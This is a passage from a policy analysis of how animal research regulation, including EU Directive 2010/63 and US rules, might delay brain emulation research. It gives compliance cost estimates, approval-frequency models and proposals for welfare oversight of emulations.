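The Directive protected cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, whereas the previous EU law had covered only vertebrates. This is the closest precedent for protecting emulations, because lawmakers had to decide whether to regulate research on beings very different from us without being sure that those beings could suffer.

In 2004 the Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority which invertebrates might be sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pain. The Directive's preamble says there is scientific evidence that cephalopods can suffer. Lawmakers acted on that evidence without waiting for proof, which may never be available for an animal whose nervous system is so unlike ours, with most of its neurons in its arms.

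Other governments protected different sets of species. By 2008, New Zealand protected crabs and crayfish as well as squid and octopuses. Norway covered crustaceans, and India covered every animal species. In the United States, animal protection groups petitioned NIH in 2020 to include cephalopods in its rules, and in September 2023 NIH asked for comments on proposed guidance for the care and oversight of these animals.

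European scientists did not seem to find it odd that the Directive had added the octopus. In the ANIMPACT survey, 19 percent of respondents called severe procedures unacceptable on an octopus, compared with 14 percent for a fish, 30 percent for a pig and 56 percent for a chimpanzee. The difference between octopus and fish was about three people. Respondents most often based their answers on how much they thought each species could suffer. But the survey came after the law had changed, so the Directive may have influenced some of these views.

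Nobody appears to have measured how protection affected European cephalopod research. Official statistics can't show a before-and-after change, because EU countries did not have to count cephalopods until they had to protect them. A study could instead compare the number of scientific papers from Europe and the United States, where the rules did not change. Papers on sea slugs, which neither system protects, could show whether European research on marine animals was changing anyway. The field is small, so a single laboratory opening or closing could distort the result.

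Emulation researchers would face some of the same difficulties as octopus researchers. Reviewers of the first octopus projects had little relevant experience, and scientists had to work out how to recognize pain in an animal without facial expressions and which drugs relieve it. Both questions would be harder to answer for an emulation. Emulation researchers would also have no equivalent of the system that octopus researchers joined, which already had trained inspectors, application forms and decades of experience with other animals.

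### The push to replace animal tests

Governments have recently begun to move research away from animals on purpose. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out animal testing requirements for antibody drugs and some other medicines. In December, it proposed guidance that would let companies shorten or skip six-month monkey studies for certain antibodies. NIH said in July 2025 that its new funding calls would no longer be limited to animal models, and it later announced the $88 million for infrastructure described earlier.

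Britain published a strategy for replacing animal research in November 2025, with dates for ending particular tests. It also aims to cut the use of dogs and monkeys in certain drug studies by at least 35 percent by 2030. The European Commission promised in 2023 to draw up a plan for ending animal tests in chemical safety assessment.

Unlike welfare review, these programmes pay for alternatives or remove a legal reason to use animals. A company that drops a six-month monkey study may save time and money, so redirecting research in this way could speed it up. But a replacement might miss a danger that the animal test would have detected.

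Most of the programmes' firm commitments concern safety testing, which made up about 22 percent of European animal use when the Commission assessed the Directive in 2008. Most of the rest was basic and applied research, including brain research. Researchers can use cell-based tests to check whether a chemical irritates the skin, but not to study how a monkey pays attention. So far, the programmes consist largely of funding, guidance and targets, and it is too early to tell how many animals they will replace.

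The rabbit test for fever-causing contaminants suggests that replacing an animal test could be slow even when a good alternative exists. Drug makers used to inject samples into rabbits to check for these contaminants. By 2008, European experts had validated five methods that use human blood cells instead, and the European Commission estimated that these could spare about 200,000 rabbits a year. The European Pharmacopoeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, did not finish removing the rabbit test from its requirements until 2025.

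## How far do animal rules already govern brain emulation research?

Animal law already covers emulation research that uses living fish, mice or monkeys, so the record of what regulation has cost applies directly to this work. The law doesn't cover software or research on worms and flies, where emulation is most advanced. Compliance probably cost well under 1 percent of the budget for the largest detailed map of mouse brain so far. The rules are more likely to slow long recordings from awake animals and any work on monkeys.

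### Where emulation stands in late 2026

Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of any animal's brain, not even that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 300 neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a 2024 model called BAAIWorm simulates 136 of those neurons and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. Scientists have mapped the worm's wiring about ten times, but they mainly lack recordings of neural activity in living worms. One of the larger studies recorded about 150 neurons in each of some 60 worms, for 16 minutes at a time.

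Fruit fly research has moved faster. Scientists published the wiring of a female fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons, in 2024, and that of a male's brain and nerve cord in September 2026. The male map has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. One model based on the female map has a single adjustable number, the overall strength of the connections. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it correctly predicted 91 percent of 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming. In November 2026, researchers presented a model that connects the fly's wiring to a simulated body with 96 leg muscles. When they prompted it to turn, some of its neurons behaved much as they do in a living fly, according to a Chinese newspaper report by 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*.

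However, lifelike movement is weak evidence of emulation. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked like a fly, although no such animal could exist. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at popular videos in which the male fly's brain seemed to play games. One video's creator said the system had learned a single music track and couldn't play others.

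Zebrafish larvae have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so scientists can watch most of the brain at once. One team recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single larva for two hours. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected a map of the same fish's wiring in about a year.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest detailed map covers about 0.2 percent of it. Current projects aim to map 2 to 3 percent. In November 2025, the Allen Institute announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons (Dueweke, 2025). The simulation can't be a copy of one mouse's cortex, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex.

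### Which animals the law covers

| Animal | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, fruit fly | Not covered | Not covered |
| Zebrafish | From hatching, under the Public Health Service Policy | Once the larva feeds independently |
| Mouse | Live mice, under the same policy | From the last third of development in the womb |
| Macaque | Animal Welfare Act, and the policy where it applies | As for mice, with extra rules for primates |

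The threshold for zebrafish matters because scientists usually study the larvae when they are five to seven days old. Norecopa's *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes* notes that neither EU nor Norwegian law gives an exact age for independent feeding. Laboratories commonly use five days after fertilisation as the threshold. A European team that recorded from four-day-old larvae and killed them the same day would therefore probably not need project authorisation. But larvae only start learning to ignore repeated stimuli at about five days, so the team would lose the chance to study learning.

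Under the EU Directive, killing an animal solely for its organs or tissues also does not count as a procedure. A European laboratory that only wanted to map the wiring of a mouse's brain would therefore not need project authorisation, although the rules on housing and humane killing would still apply. It would need authorisation if it first recorded from the living brain, as emulation requires.

### What one mouse map cost

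MICrONS, a project to record and map a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, is the best test of the burden of compliance. The US government began the $100 million project in 2016, according to The New York Times (2025). *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports that scientists at Baylor College of Medicine operated on 31 mice, shortlisted eight and chose one to map. They recorded from that mouse while it watched videos with its head held still, then shipped it to the Allen Institute in Seattle. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* adds that the institute quarantined its mice for one to three days before killing them. The mapped mouse was 64 days old when the experiments began and 87 days old when it died.

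| Step | Scale | Animal committee approval |
|---|---|---|
| Skull surgery | 31 mice | Yes |
| Recording from the awake mouse | 14 sessions of about 84 minutes | Yes |
| Quarantine and killing | 1–3 days in quarantine | Yes |
| Slicing the tissue | 27,972 slices in 12 days | No |
| Imaging the slices | About six months on five microscopes | No |
| Checking the reconstruction | 1,046,656 corrections by September 2024 | No |

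Committees at Baylor and the Allen Institute approved the animal work. Baylor's committee also approved recordings from ten more mice for a companion study, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. The project therefore used at least 41 mice. Work done after the mice were killed needed no animal review.

There appears to be no published figure for the project's compliance costs, but the European estimates give a rough idea. Authorisation cost up to €12,000 per project, or about 340 hours of work. Two approvals at that price would cost less than $30,000, or about 0.03 percent of $100 million. Even if veterinary care, housing standards and inspections made the true cost ten times higher, it would be only 0.3 percent.

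Comparing working hours gives a similar result. Software made at least 164,000 of the corrections, which leaves about 880,000 for human checkers. Bae and colleagues say a full-time checker can make 400 to 600 corrections a week when extending axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals. At that rate, the checking would have taken 59,000 to 88,000 hours, compared with about 680 hours for two approvals. Extending axons is the slowest kind of correction, so this probably overstates the checking time. If the checking took a third as long, the approvals would still equal only 2 to 3 percent of it.

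These figures support the view that animal rules are a small share of the cost of mapping a brain. This is partly because few animals are used, and partly because committees review protocols rather than individual mice. The cost therefore depends heavily on how many institutions take part. Seven American committees and one Chinese committee oversaw the work for *Cellular anatomy of the mouse primary motor cortex*. Eight approvals at €12,000 each would cost €96,000, still very little compared with the cost of a large brain map.

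Compliance is a small share of the budget mostly because slicing, imaging and checking are so expensive. A study that only records brain activity avoids those costs. For *High sensitivity mapping of brain-wide functional networks in awake mice*, a team in France used ultrasound on 12 mice and still needed an ethics committee's approval. Compliance in a study like that probably takes closer to the usual 3 to 4 percent of the budget.

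At past prices, compliance would be an even smaller share of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human checking. But AI is making the checking much cheaper, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that mapping could cost about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $70 million for a mouse. If compliance cost $300,000, it would still be only 0.4 percent of that.

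### Longer recordings from awake animals

The rules could cause delay even if they cost little. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says the main barrier to better models is the lack of good experimental data, and much of that data has to come from living animals.

Worm research gives some idea of how much data emulation might need. One group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 steps ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting 180 steps ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, roughly 30 times as many. One large collaboration has recorded from 115 mice, and the same increase would bring that to 3,450. The comparison is loose because the worm networks were trained without a wiring diagram, and a model that had one might need far less data. But a committee would scrutinize a request for thousands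 of mice much more closely than one for 31.

Scientists could instead record from each mouse for longer. The MICrONS mouse spent almost 20 hours over about a week with its head restrained. The glass windows implanted in a mouse's skull can stay clear for at least 11 weeks, so the same pace could give more than 200 hours. This would use fewer animals but could make each one suffer more, so the goals of reduction and refinement could conflict. Committees could reasonably disagree about which to put first.

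The MICrONS mouse mostly watched short video clips. A model fitted only to recordings of a calm mouse watching videos may be wrong about a mouse that is frightened or in pain, so a faithful emulation may need recordings of those states too. Those experiments would be harder to justify under harm-benefit analysis, and the scientists might need several amendments as they learned which recordings the model lacked.

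Physics may limit these experiments before the law does. Light can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain, and no foreseeable technique can record every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning to predict neural activity from wiring in worms, flies and larval fish, then applying the results to mice. If that works, many of the most demanding experiments will use animals that the law doesn't protect, or protects only from a certain age.

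### A step through monkeys

A human brain is roughly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so researchers may want to test their methods on a monkey first. The EU Directive makes this harder by requiring an individual history file for every monkey, yearly inspections and retrospective assessment, and by barring primate projects from its simplified approval procedure.

This paperwork would cost little compared with a brain map. The larger risk is a refusal or a lawsuit, like those in Zurich and Bremen. If a mapping project depended on recordings from one of the few laboratories that work with monkeys, a court case there could delay the whole project.

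Emulation researchers might not need monkeys. They already study small samples of human brain tissue and record brain activity in some patients during medical care. That work falls under rules on human research, not animal law. A team could go straight from mice to people, but it would then have no whole brain of intermediate size to find its mistakes on.

### The law stops at the animal

No animal research law in the United States or the EU covers software built from an animal's brain. The EU Directive applies to "live non-human vertebrate animals" and "live cephalopods", and its protection ends when scientists kill the animal, rehome it or return it to a suitable habitat. The Public Health Service Policy covers live vertebrates. The Animal Welfare Act's definition of an animal includes dead animals of the species it covers, such as monkeys, according to GovInfo. It does not include scans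 of their brains.

If a company built a perfect emulation of the MICrONS mouse tomorrow, it could run a million copies in simulated pain without asking any animal committee for approval. After the fly videos spread, one person online worried that people were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault replied that these models are not conscious. He is probably right about today's models, but no animal committee has to consider whether any future model is conscious.

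Regulators would find it hard to close this gap by reinterpreting existing laws. Paulus-Jagric (2005), in *Laboratory Animals*, describes how Congress, government agencies and courts argued for nearly forty years over how far the Animal Welfare Act should protect rats, mice and birds. Since the status of living mice took that long to settle, lawmakers would almost certainly need to write new rules for emulated ones. The European Union set a precedent when it extended its rules to cephalopods and late-stage mammal foetuses.

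Until the law changes, it could encourage the use of emulations. If an emulated mouse became good enough to replace a living one in an experiment, the Directive's replacement rule would oblige European scientists to use the emulation, even if it could suffer just as much.

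## Does the animal record carry over to emulations running as software?

We can use the animal record to estimate roughly how long one approval of an emulation study would take, but not how many approvals researchers would need. The number of approvals matters more than the time each one takes. A 56-day wait barely delays a five-year programme that needs approval once, but a team that had to wait that long before every two-week run would work at a fifth of its normal speed. Neither the United States nor the EU has a rule for emulations yet, so any estimate of the number has to start from what people have proposed.

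### Proposals for oversight

The simplest proposal is Sandberg's 2014 principle of analogy. BioEdge quotes him as recommending that people "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original and treat it accordingly. In *Uploading the Mind*, he told Live Science that it would be hard to prove whether software can suffer, so researchers should be cautious.

A government could turn Sandberg's moral principle into a rule by requiring for an emulation whatever the law requires for the same experiment on the living animal. Experiments on an emulated mouse would then need a committee's approval in the United States and project authorisation in Europe. Experiments on an emulated worm or fly would need no approval, because experiments on living ones need none. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018), however, argues that an emulated insect might have some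 form of consciousness, and therefore offers a chance to write ethical guidelines before anyone emulates a person.

In *We Give Mice Ethical Protections-So Why Not AIs?* (RealClearBooks, 2019), the philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel proposed committees to review AI research. They noted that people and animals gained protection in research only after serious abuses came to light (The Next Web copy, 2019). The committees would include AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists and interested community members (Big Think version). They would weigh a study's risks against its benefits, which American animal committees don't have to do. Basl and Schwitzgebel expected the committees to approve all the AI research of the time. If so, the committees would at first add paperwork and waiting but wouldn't prevent any experiments.

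More recent proposals rely mostly on voluntary commitments. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) sets out five principles for organisations whose systems might become conscious. Under these principles, an organisation should build such a system only if the work would help protect future ones and the organisation has taken effective steps to limit suffering. It should also progress gradually, studying the systems it has before building more advanced ones, and consult outside experts on whether to continue.

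Requiring emulation teams to move gradually from simpler animals to more complex ones could cause more delay than any application form. A team that had emulated a larval fish would have to understand what the fish might experience before starting on a mouse. That study would hold up the rest of the project, and nobody can say for how long.

*Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (Wolfson, 2026) proposes three levels of protection. A system with no sign of inner experience gets the same care as equipment, one that shows distress or preferences gets partial protection, and one that reviewers know or strongly presume to be conscious gets full moral consideration. Because a system could become conscious during an experiment, Wolfson wants continuous monitoring, with an immediate halt and a reassessment if signs of consciousness appear. A mouse emulation would probably show distress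 and preferences as soon as it worked, which would trigger the halt.

Some philosophers think oversight is not enough. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds a human emulation called Emma. To make her safe and useful, the company deceives her in tests, erases her memories and returns her to earlier states. In one stage of testing she lives through about 10 million subjective years in just under two calendar years. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such beings until they have resolved the ethical problems. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a worldwide moratorium on creating artificial conscious experience until 2050. A moratorium that covered emulation would delay it by decades, and the costs of ordinary animal review would not help estimate that delay.

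### Who thinks review is premature or mistaken

In *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Gary Comstock argues that today's AI doesn't need a review board. He lists five capacities of a simple mind such as a dog's, and thinks Anthropic's model Claude has four of them, including concepts and causal reasoning, but lacks the fifth, the ability to feel. Comstock suspects that feeling requires living tissue, because pain and hunger signal the state of a body that can be injured or die. He calls this "a considered hunch" and accepts that future systems might need protection.

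An emulation is a harder case for Comstock than a chatbot. It would copy the brain circuits that regulate an animal's body, and researchers might connect it to a simulated body that could be hungry or hurt. He could reply that a simulated body has nothing real at stake. If lawmakers accepted that reply, welfare rules would not delay emulation software.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, accepts that emulations may need protection but doubts that a central board would provide it, because board members and regulators can be as selfish or ignorant as the scientists they oversee. He finds little solid evidence that review boards protect human subjects, and notes that the Animal Welfare Act leaves out the rats and mice that laboratories use most. He would prefer competing institutions. Emulated people could earn money and hire protection agencies, switching if one served them badly,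 or they could choose among countries that wanted their taxes.

Chomanski concedes that this would probably fail for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts. He suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Scientists could then start experiments without waiting for permission, but they might be sued afterwards. He also suggests that companies could sell scientists liability insurance. Insurers might insist on reviewing experiments first, which would bring back some of the wait.

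Even supporters of oversight are wary of copying animal research committees. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) note that researchers find these committees needlessly burdensome, while ethicists find them far too permissive. They treat the committees as a partial model and recommend that AI companies begin with easy steps, such as appointing an officer responsible for AI welfare. *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like?* proposes light review that companies could run themselves, and warns that adding a lot of red tape to safety research now would be bad. People who want emulation early for safety reasons share this worry.

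### What would happen to each animal requirement

Emulations would avoid most of the cost of housing and veterinary care, because an emulated mouse needs no cage or food and can't catch an infection. But housing was only about a quarter of the extra cost forecast for the Directive, and most of the rest would still apply to emulations.

Security might partly take the place of housing. Sandberg points out that anyone with access to the computer could erase, alter or copy an emulation, and suggests encryption or tamper-resistant hardware. He also thinks flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged human emulations, which researchers would have a duty to look after.

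The rules on killing animals would need rewriting for emulations. An animal's death ends its suffering and the laboratory's responsibility for it, but a saved emulation can stay on a disk indefinitely. If researchers delete a running copy and restart it from the previous day's backup, the emulation loses only a day of memories, which Sandberg regards as a partial death that may be less bad than an ordinary one. A rule would have to define which deletions count as killing. If the rule forbade all deletions, a team that made a new version every day would have to keep more than 1,800 versions after five years.

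Inspection could be cheaper and more thorough for emulations than for animals, and compliance could place little burden on honest researchers. A computer can log the length of every run, what the emulation experienced and what the researchers changed, whereas an inspector who visits twice a year sees little of what happens to laboratory mice. Enforcement could still be difficult, because someone who wanted to avoid inspection could copy the emulation to a rented computer in another country. Chomanski suggests that protection agencies might look for secret laboratories by monitoring energy use.

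#### Refinement

Refinement might be the easiest requirement to meet. Researchers could pause an emulation at the first sign of distress, restore an earlier state or block its pain signals. Sandberg has suggested virtual painkillers, or leaving the pain system out altogether. That might be acceptable in a study of vision, but a mouse emulation that can't feel pain is no longer a faithful copy of a normal mouse. *The 3Rs principles and genetic pain disenhancement*, which discusses engineering animals to feel less pain, argues that removing pain doesn't settle every moral question, because an animal's abilities, flourishing and death also matter.

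The larger problem is that nobody has a validated measure of suffering in software. Scientists do know that lifting mice by the tail causes stress and anxiety, according to The Biologist's *Ethical, impactful and better science*, so laboratories can adopt a gentler method. For *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), researchers exposed a model to harsh criticism. They found no established standard for how unpleasant a stimulus could acceptably be, so they ran pilot tests to choose a level.

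*The Pain Axis* (2026) looked for signs of pain in language models by altering the models' internal activity. Where possible, it used the weakest alteration that produced a measurable response, and it used as few test items as its statistics allowed. No law required this refinement and reduction. But a weaker alteration is kinder only if suffering rises with its strength, which nobody has shown.

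Suffering may be easier to judge in an emulation than in a language model. Long and colleagues warn that AI systems designed to imitate people can behave as if they were conscious when they are not. An emulated mouse would react to injury because its simulated circuits worked like a mouse's, and researchers could compare its activity with recordings from living mice in pain. A close match would show that the emulation processes injury as a mouse does, but it wouldn't prove that the emulation feels anything. The comparison would also require mice to be in pain.

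Wolfson adds that the tests most likely to reveal suffering may also cause it. One example is cutting off all of a system's input to see whether it becomes distressed. An emulated brain running without simulated senses would already have no input. A cautious reviewer might therefore require researchers to build a virtual body and surroundings before first switching the emulation on, and building them could take longer than the review.

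#### Replacement

Replacement makes little sense when the aim is to build the emulation itself. Butlin and Lappas suggest experimenting on simpler systems, which here could mean a fly or a single region of the mouse brain. Emulation teams would probably start there anyway because it is cheaper, so a rule requiring it might add little delay at first. It would add more once a team was ready to emulate a whole mouse brain but reviewers wanted it to keep working on parts.

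Replacement would make sense again once researchers used emulations as a tool. A company that wanted to test a painkiller could use living mice, an emulated mouse or a cruder model that is less likely to suffer. If the law protected living and emulated mice equally, reviewers would have to choose between them, and the 3Rs include no rule for doing so.

#### Reduction and the problem of copies

To reduce the number of animals, reviewers first have to count them. Suppose a team saves an emulated mouse just before a mild electric shock, then runs 1,000 copies for ten minutes each. The team has used one mouse if reviewers count brains and 1,000 if they count copies. If they instead add up the time the copies experience, the total is about seven days.

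Butlin and Lappas recommend running fewer copies for less total time, but the two goals can conflict. Running one copy for a month involves fewer copies than running 1,000 for ten minutes each, but it produces about four times as much total experience. *Replication Ethics* considers whether several identical emulated lives matter as much as the same number of different ones, and that question is also unsettled.

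Speed makes counting harder still. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a living brain would experience more than five years in a weekend, longer than a laboratory mouse normally lives. A limit on the number of copies or calendar time would not prevent this, so a sensible rule would probably have to limit subjective time as well.

Scientists use several mice because mice differ, but copies of an emulated mouse that start from the same state and receive the same input will all do the same thing, unless the software includes randomness. Repeating the run would add no information, so researchers would lose almost nothing if exact repeats were banned. To find out whether a result holds for other mice, they would have to scan other mice, and animal law already covers that scanning.

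How the rules count emulations could affect delay more than any other detail. Animal approvals normally cover a stated number of animals. If emulation rules counted every copy as an animal, a programmer who restarted an emulation 200 times in a day to find a bug could use up the year's allowance and have to apply for an amendment.

### How often researchers need approval

Zanichelli and colleagues describe emulation research as a loop in which researchers run a model, find where it fails, and use that to decide what to measure or change next. Suppose one pass through the loop takes *C* days, approval takes *W* days, and each approval covers *n* passes. If the team can do nothing useful while it waits, its work takes 1 + *W*/(*nC*) times as long as it would without review.

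The table applies this to a programme of 130 two-week cycles, which would take five years without review. The wait is the 40 working days (56 calendar days) that the Directive allows for an ordinary application.

| Each approval covers | Total time | Compared with no review |
|---|---|---|
| The whole programme | 5.1 years | 1.03 times as long |
| One year of work (26 cycles) | 5.7 years | 1.15 times as long |
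| Ten cycles | 7 years | 1.4 times as long |
| One cycle | 25 years | 5 times as long |

The same official deadline adds about 3 percent in the first row and 400 percent in the last. In the last case, a team could keep its staff busy by working on five unrelated questions, with one running while the other four waited for approval. Each would still take five times as long to answer, so this wouldn't help much if the goal were to finish one emulation.

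The last row shows what a badly designed rule could do, and no existing animal law works that way. But emulation researchers might end up in the middle rows without anyone intending it. If officials required an amendment for each important change to the model, a broad approval would quickly become a series of narrow ones. Wolfson's reassessments could have the same effect if the emulation often showed signs of distress.

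A government could avoid most of this delay by approving a range of runs in advance. It might allow any stimulus below a certain strength, up to a fixed total of subjective hours, as long as software paused the emulation when it detected signs of distress. But someone would have to choose the limits and the signs of distress without a validated measure of suffering.

Part of the loop also runs through living animals, and faster software wouldn't shorten the wait for permission to do those experiments.

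### What happens when AI speeds up the work

AI could make research much faster without speeding up approval. According to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI models already do a growing share of AI research, much of which involves experiments on other models. AI can also help with the paperwork. *EthicAlly* (2025), for example, describes a prototype that helps social scientists prepare for ethics review.

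Suppose AI lets an emulation team do five years of work in six months. A single 56-day wait for approval would then add about 31 percent to the project instead of 3 percent. If the team needed approval for every two-week cycle of work, each cycle would take 70 days including the wait. Even if AI cut the research time to zero, the cycle would still take 56 days, a saving of only a fifth. Speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time, a pattern computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

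AI might shorten the review too. Forty working days is a maximum, and an official with good software might need only one day. *Seeking feedback and collaborators for an AI welfare project* proposes a panel of different AI models to review AI evaluations for welfare concerns, which could probably respond within minutes. Monthly committee meetings, public consultations and court cases would be harder to speed up. AI could also lengthen the queue, because scientists would submit more applications if they were easy to write, and the authorities might not hire more staff.

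### Which past cases should forecasters use?

The best argument for using animal research as the reference class is that emulation rules would probably grow out of animal rules. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. They were writing about human-like AI, but the same reasoning applies to a mouse and its emulation. Lawmakers who accepted it could extend existing animal research rules to emulations, as the EU extended its rules to octopuses. Many universities that might emulate a mouse also have animal committees, whose members would keep their habits of adding requirements and deciding inconsistently. Animal research is the best evidence of how these institutions behave, even if software has little in common with a mouse.

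The best argument against applying the animal record to emulations is that animal review is manageable for reasons that may not hold for software. Surgery, recovery and ageing take weeks or months, so researchers can often tolerate waiting a few more weeks for permission. Reviewers also know a good deal about what hurts a mouse and how to relieve its pain. With emulations, officials who don't know how to judge severity could have to review work that changes daily. They might ask many more questions than animal reviewers do, or give up and approve everything.

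This objection is stronger for waiting time than for compliance cost. Preparing an application could well take similar work for a living mouse and an emulated one. But the length of the review and how often researchers need one depend on rules that nobody has written.

Brain organoids, small clusters of brain cells that scientists grow from stem cells, are a closer match than animals for the uncertainty about whether emulations can suffer. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, describes a dilemma that emulation researchers could also face. Scientists could deliberately make a conscious organoid to learn how to avoid making others, but that one might suffer. If they don't, they may cause suffering without knowing it. Some studies of disorders that involve stress may also have to put organoids under stress.

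McKeown would let research continue even if an organoid became conscious, because the medical benefits could be large. Wolfson recommends the opposite for AI, so two people facing similar uncertainty would impose very different delays. But organoids grow at the speed of living tissue, and nobody can save one and run many copies of it. They are therefore a better guide to how people argue about uncertain suffering than to how long a review of software would take.

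Human emulations could understand an experiment and refuse to take part, so the natural comparison is the review of research on people. *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like?* considers letting an AI refuse a fixed share of experiments, such as 1 percent, or interviewing many copies and cancelling the experiment for all of them if enough refuse. It also suggests that one copy's consent might not bind another. If so, researchers might need consent before every run, though asking could take minutes instead of weeks. Chomanski suggests that, before being scanned, people could hire an agency to protect their emulations.

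Human-subjects review is also relevant to emulated mice because it has already spread to a field it wasn't designed for. *EthicAlly* describes critics who say that procedures built for biomedical research don't suit social scientists' more flexible methods, and that many committees are poorly prepared to judge such work. Emulation researchers would be in a similar position if they inherited forms and deadlines designed for animal experiments. For an emulated mouse, forecasters could reasonably start with the hours per application from animal research, then use social scientists' experience to judge how much worse a poorly fitting system might be.

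## How much delay does the record predict for emulation?

If officials treated emulation like ordinary animal research, the animal record suggests that a ten-year programme would finish about eight months late. If they banned part of the work and required yearly approval, it could finish almost nine years late, but that figure depends mostly on guesses. Either delay would change which technology comes first only if emulation would otherwise have beaten de novo AI by less than that delay. Forecasters disagree about how likely that is, mainly because they disagree about when advanced AI will arrive.

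### A formula for the delay

Welfare rules can use up a team's money, forbid some of its work, or make it wait. A simple formula adds up the three effects:

*T* = *T*₀ × [1 + *p*(*m* − 1)] / (1 − *c*) + *k* × *w* × (1 − *o*)

*T* is how long the programme takes with oversight. The table defines the other terms and gives them values for two imaginary ten-year programmes, one under light oversight and one under strict.

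| Term | Meaning | Light | Strict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T*₀ | Length without oversight | 10 years | 10 years | Illustration |
| *c* | Share of the budget lost to compliance | 4% | 10% | Animal data for 4%; 10% is a guess |
| *p* | Share of the work that the rules forbid | 0 | 20% | Guess |
| *m* | How many times longer the substitute takes | No effect | 2 | Guess |
| *k* | Approvals on the critical path | 2 | 10 | Guess |
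| *w* | Wait for each approval | 85 days | 200 days | Animal data |
| *o* | Share of the wait that overlaps with other work | 50% | 0 | Guess |

Under light oversight, the team loses 4 percent of its budget, so it does 96 percent of a normal year's work each year. Ten years of work then takes 10 / 0.96 = 10.42 years. The team also waits 170 days for two approvals, but it fills half of that time with other work, so it loses 85 days, or 0.23 years. The programme takes about 10.65 years in total.

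Under strict oversight, eight years of the work go ahead as planned, and substitutes for the other two years' work take four years, for a total of 12. Losing a tenth of the budget stretches that to 13.3 years. Ten waits of 200 days each, with no other work to do in the meantime, add 5.5 years. The programme takes about 18.8 years in total.

### Where the inputs come from

The 4 percent and both waiting times come from the European Commission's 2008 assessment. In that assessment, 85 days is the midpoint of the range for the average wait, and 200 days was the longest wait in any member state. Using the recent German median of about 119 calendar days instead of 85 would lengthen the light case by only about a month.

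Four percent is probably too high for a large brain-mapping project, where compliance looks more like 0.3 percent of the budget. At that rate, the light case would finish about three months late instead of eight. The formula also assumes that the team can't raise more money. A funder could remove the delay caused by compliance costs by covering them, but more money wouldn't shorten the wait for a decision unless the authority used it to hire more staff.

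A ten-year programme would need at least two approvals under the Directive, because an authorisation lasts at most five years. At British rates, it would also need about four amendments. If every amendment took as long as a full approval and held up the work, *k* would be six and the programme would finish about 13 months late. Renewals may cause less delay than amendments, since a team can apply for one while its old permission is still valid.

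Nobody has measured *o*, even for animal research. The values of *p* and *m* have even less evidence behind them. We can't estimate them from refusal rates for animal research, because a refused project may not be on anyone's critical path. We also have no data on what share of emulation research a government might forbid.

### What makes the strict case so much longer

The strict case takes 8.2 years longer than the light one. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The middle column shows the result of making that input strict in the light case, and the last column shows the result of making it light in the strict case.

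| Input changed | Added to the light case | Removed from the strict case |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost, 4% or 10% | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
| Forbidden work, none or 20% | 2.1 years | 2.2 years |
| Number of approvals, 2 or 10 | 0.9 years | 4.4 years |
| Length of each wait, 85 or 200 days | 0.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Overlap with other work, 50% or none | 0.2 years | 2.7 years |

Paperwork accounts for about a tenth of the gap, prohibitions for about a quarter, and waiting for the remaining two-thirds or so. The formula for waiting multiplies the number of approvals, the length of each wait, and how much of the team's work stops in the meantime, so a high value for one adds little delay if another is low. Ten approvals are tolerable if each is quick or the team has other work, and a 200-day wait is tolerable if it happens only twice.

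A government that wanted to protect emulations without slowing research much would therefore do better to require fewer, broader approvals than to shorten the forms. Abolishing compliance costs would save the strict programme 1.3 years. Replacing its ten narrow approvals with two broad ones would save more than three times as much, even if each approval still took 200 days.

The delay from a prohibition depends heavily on the substitute. If the substitutes in the strict case took five times as long as the forbidden work instead of twice as long, the programme would take 25.5 years. If no substitute existed, *m* would have no finite value and the programme could not finish until the rule changed. This is a realistic worry, because scientists needed more than a decade to develop even a partial replacement for chimpanzees in hepatitis C research.

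The formula also uses typical waits, so it doesn't show rare, long delays. The Zurich monkey case took three years from approval to final judgment. If an emulation programme had a 10 percent chance of a similar dispute over an essential experiment, the average delay would rise by only 0.3 years. But the team would lose either nothing or three years, and three years is more than four times the total delay in the light case.

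### When a delay changes the order

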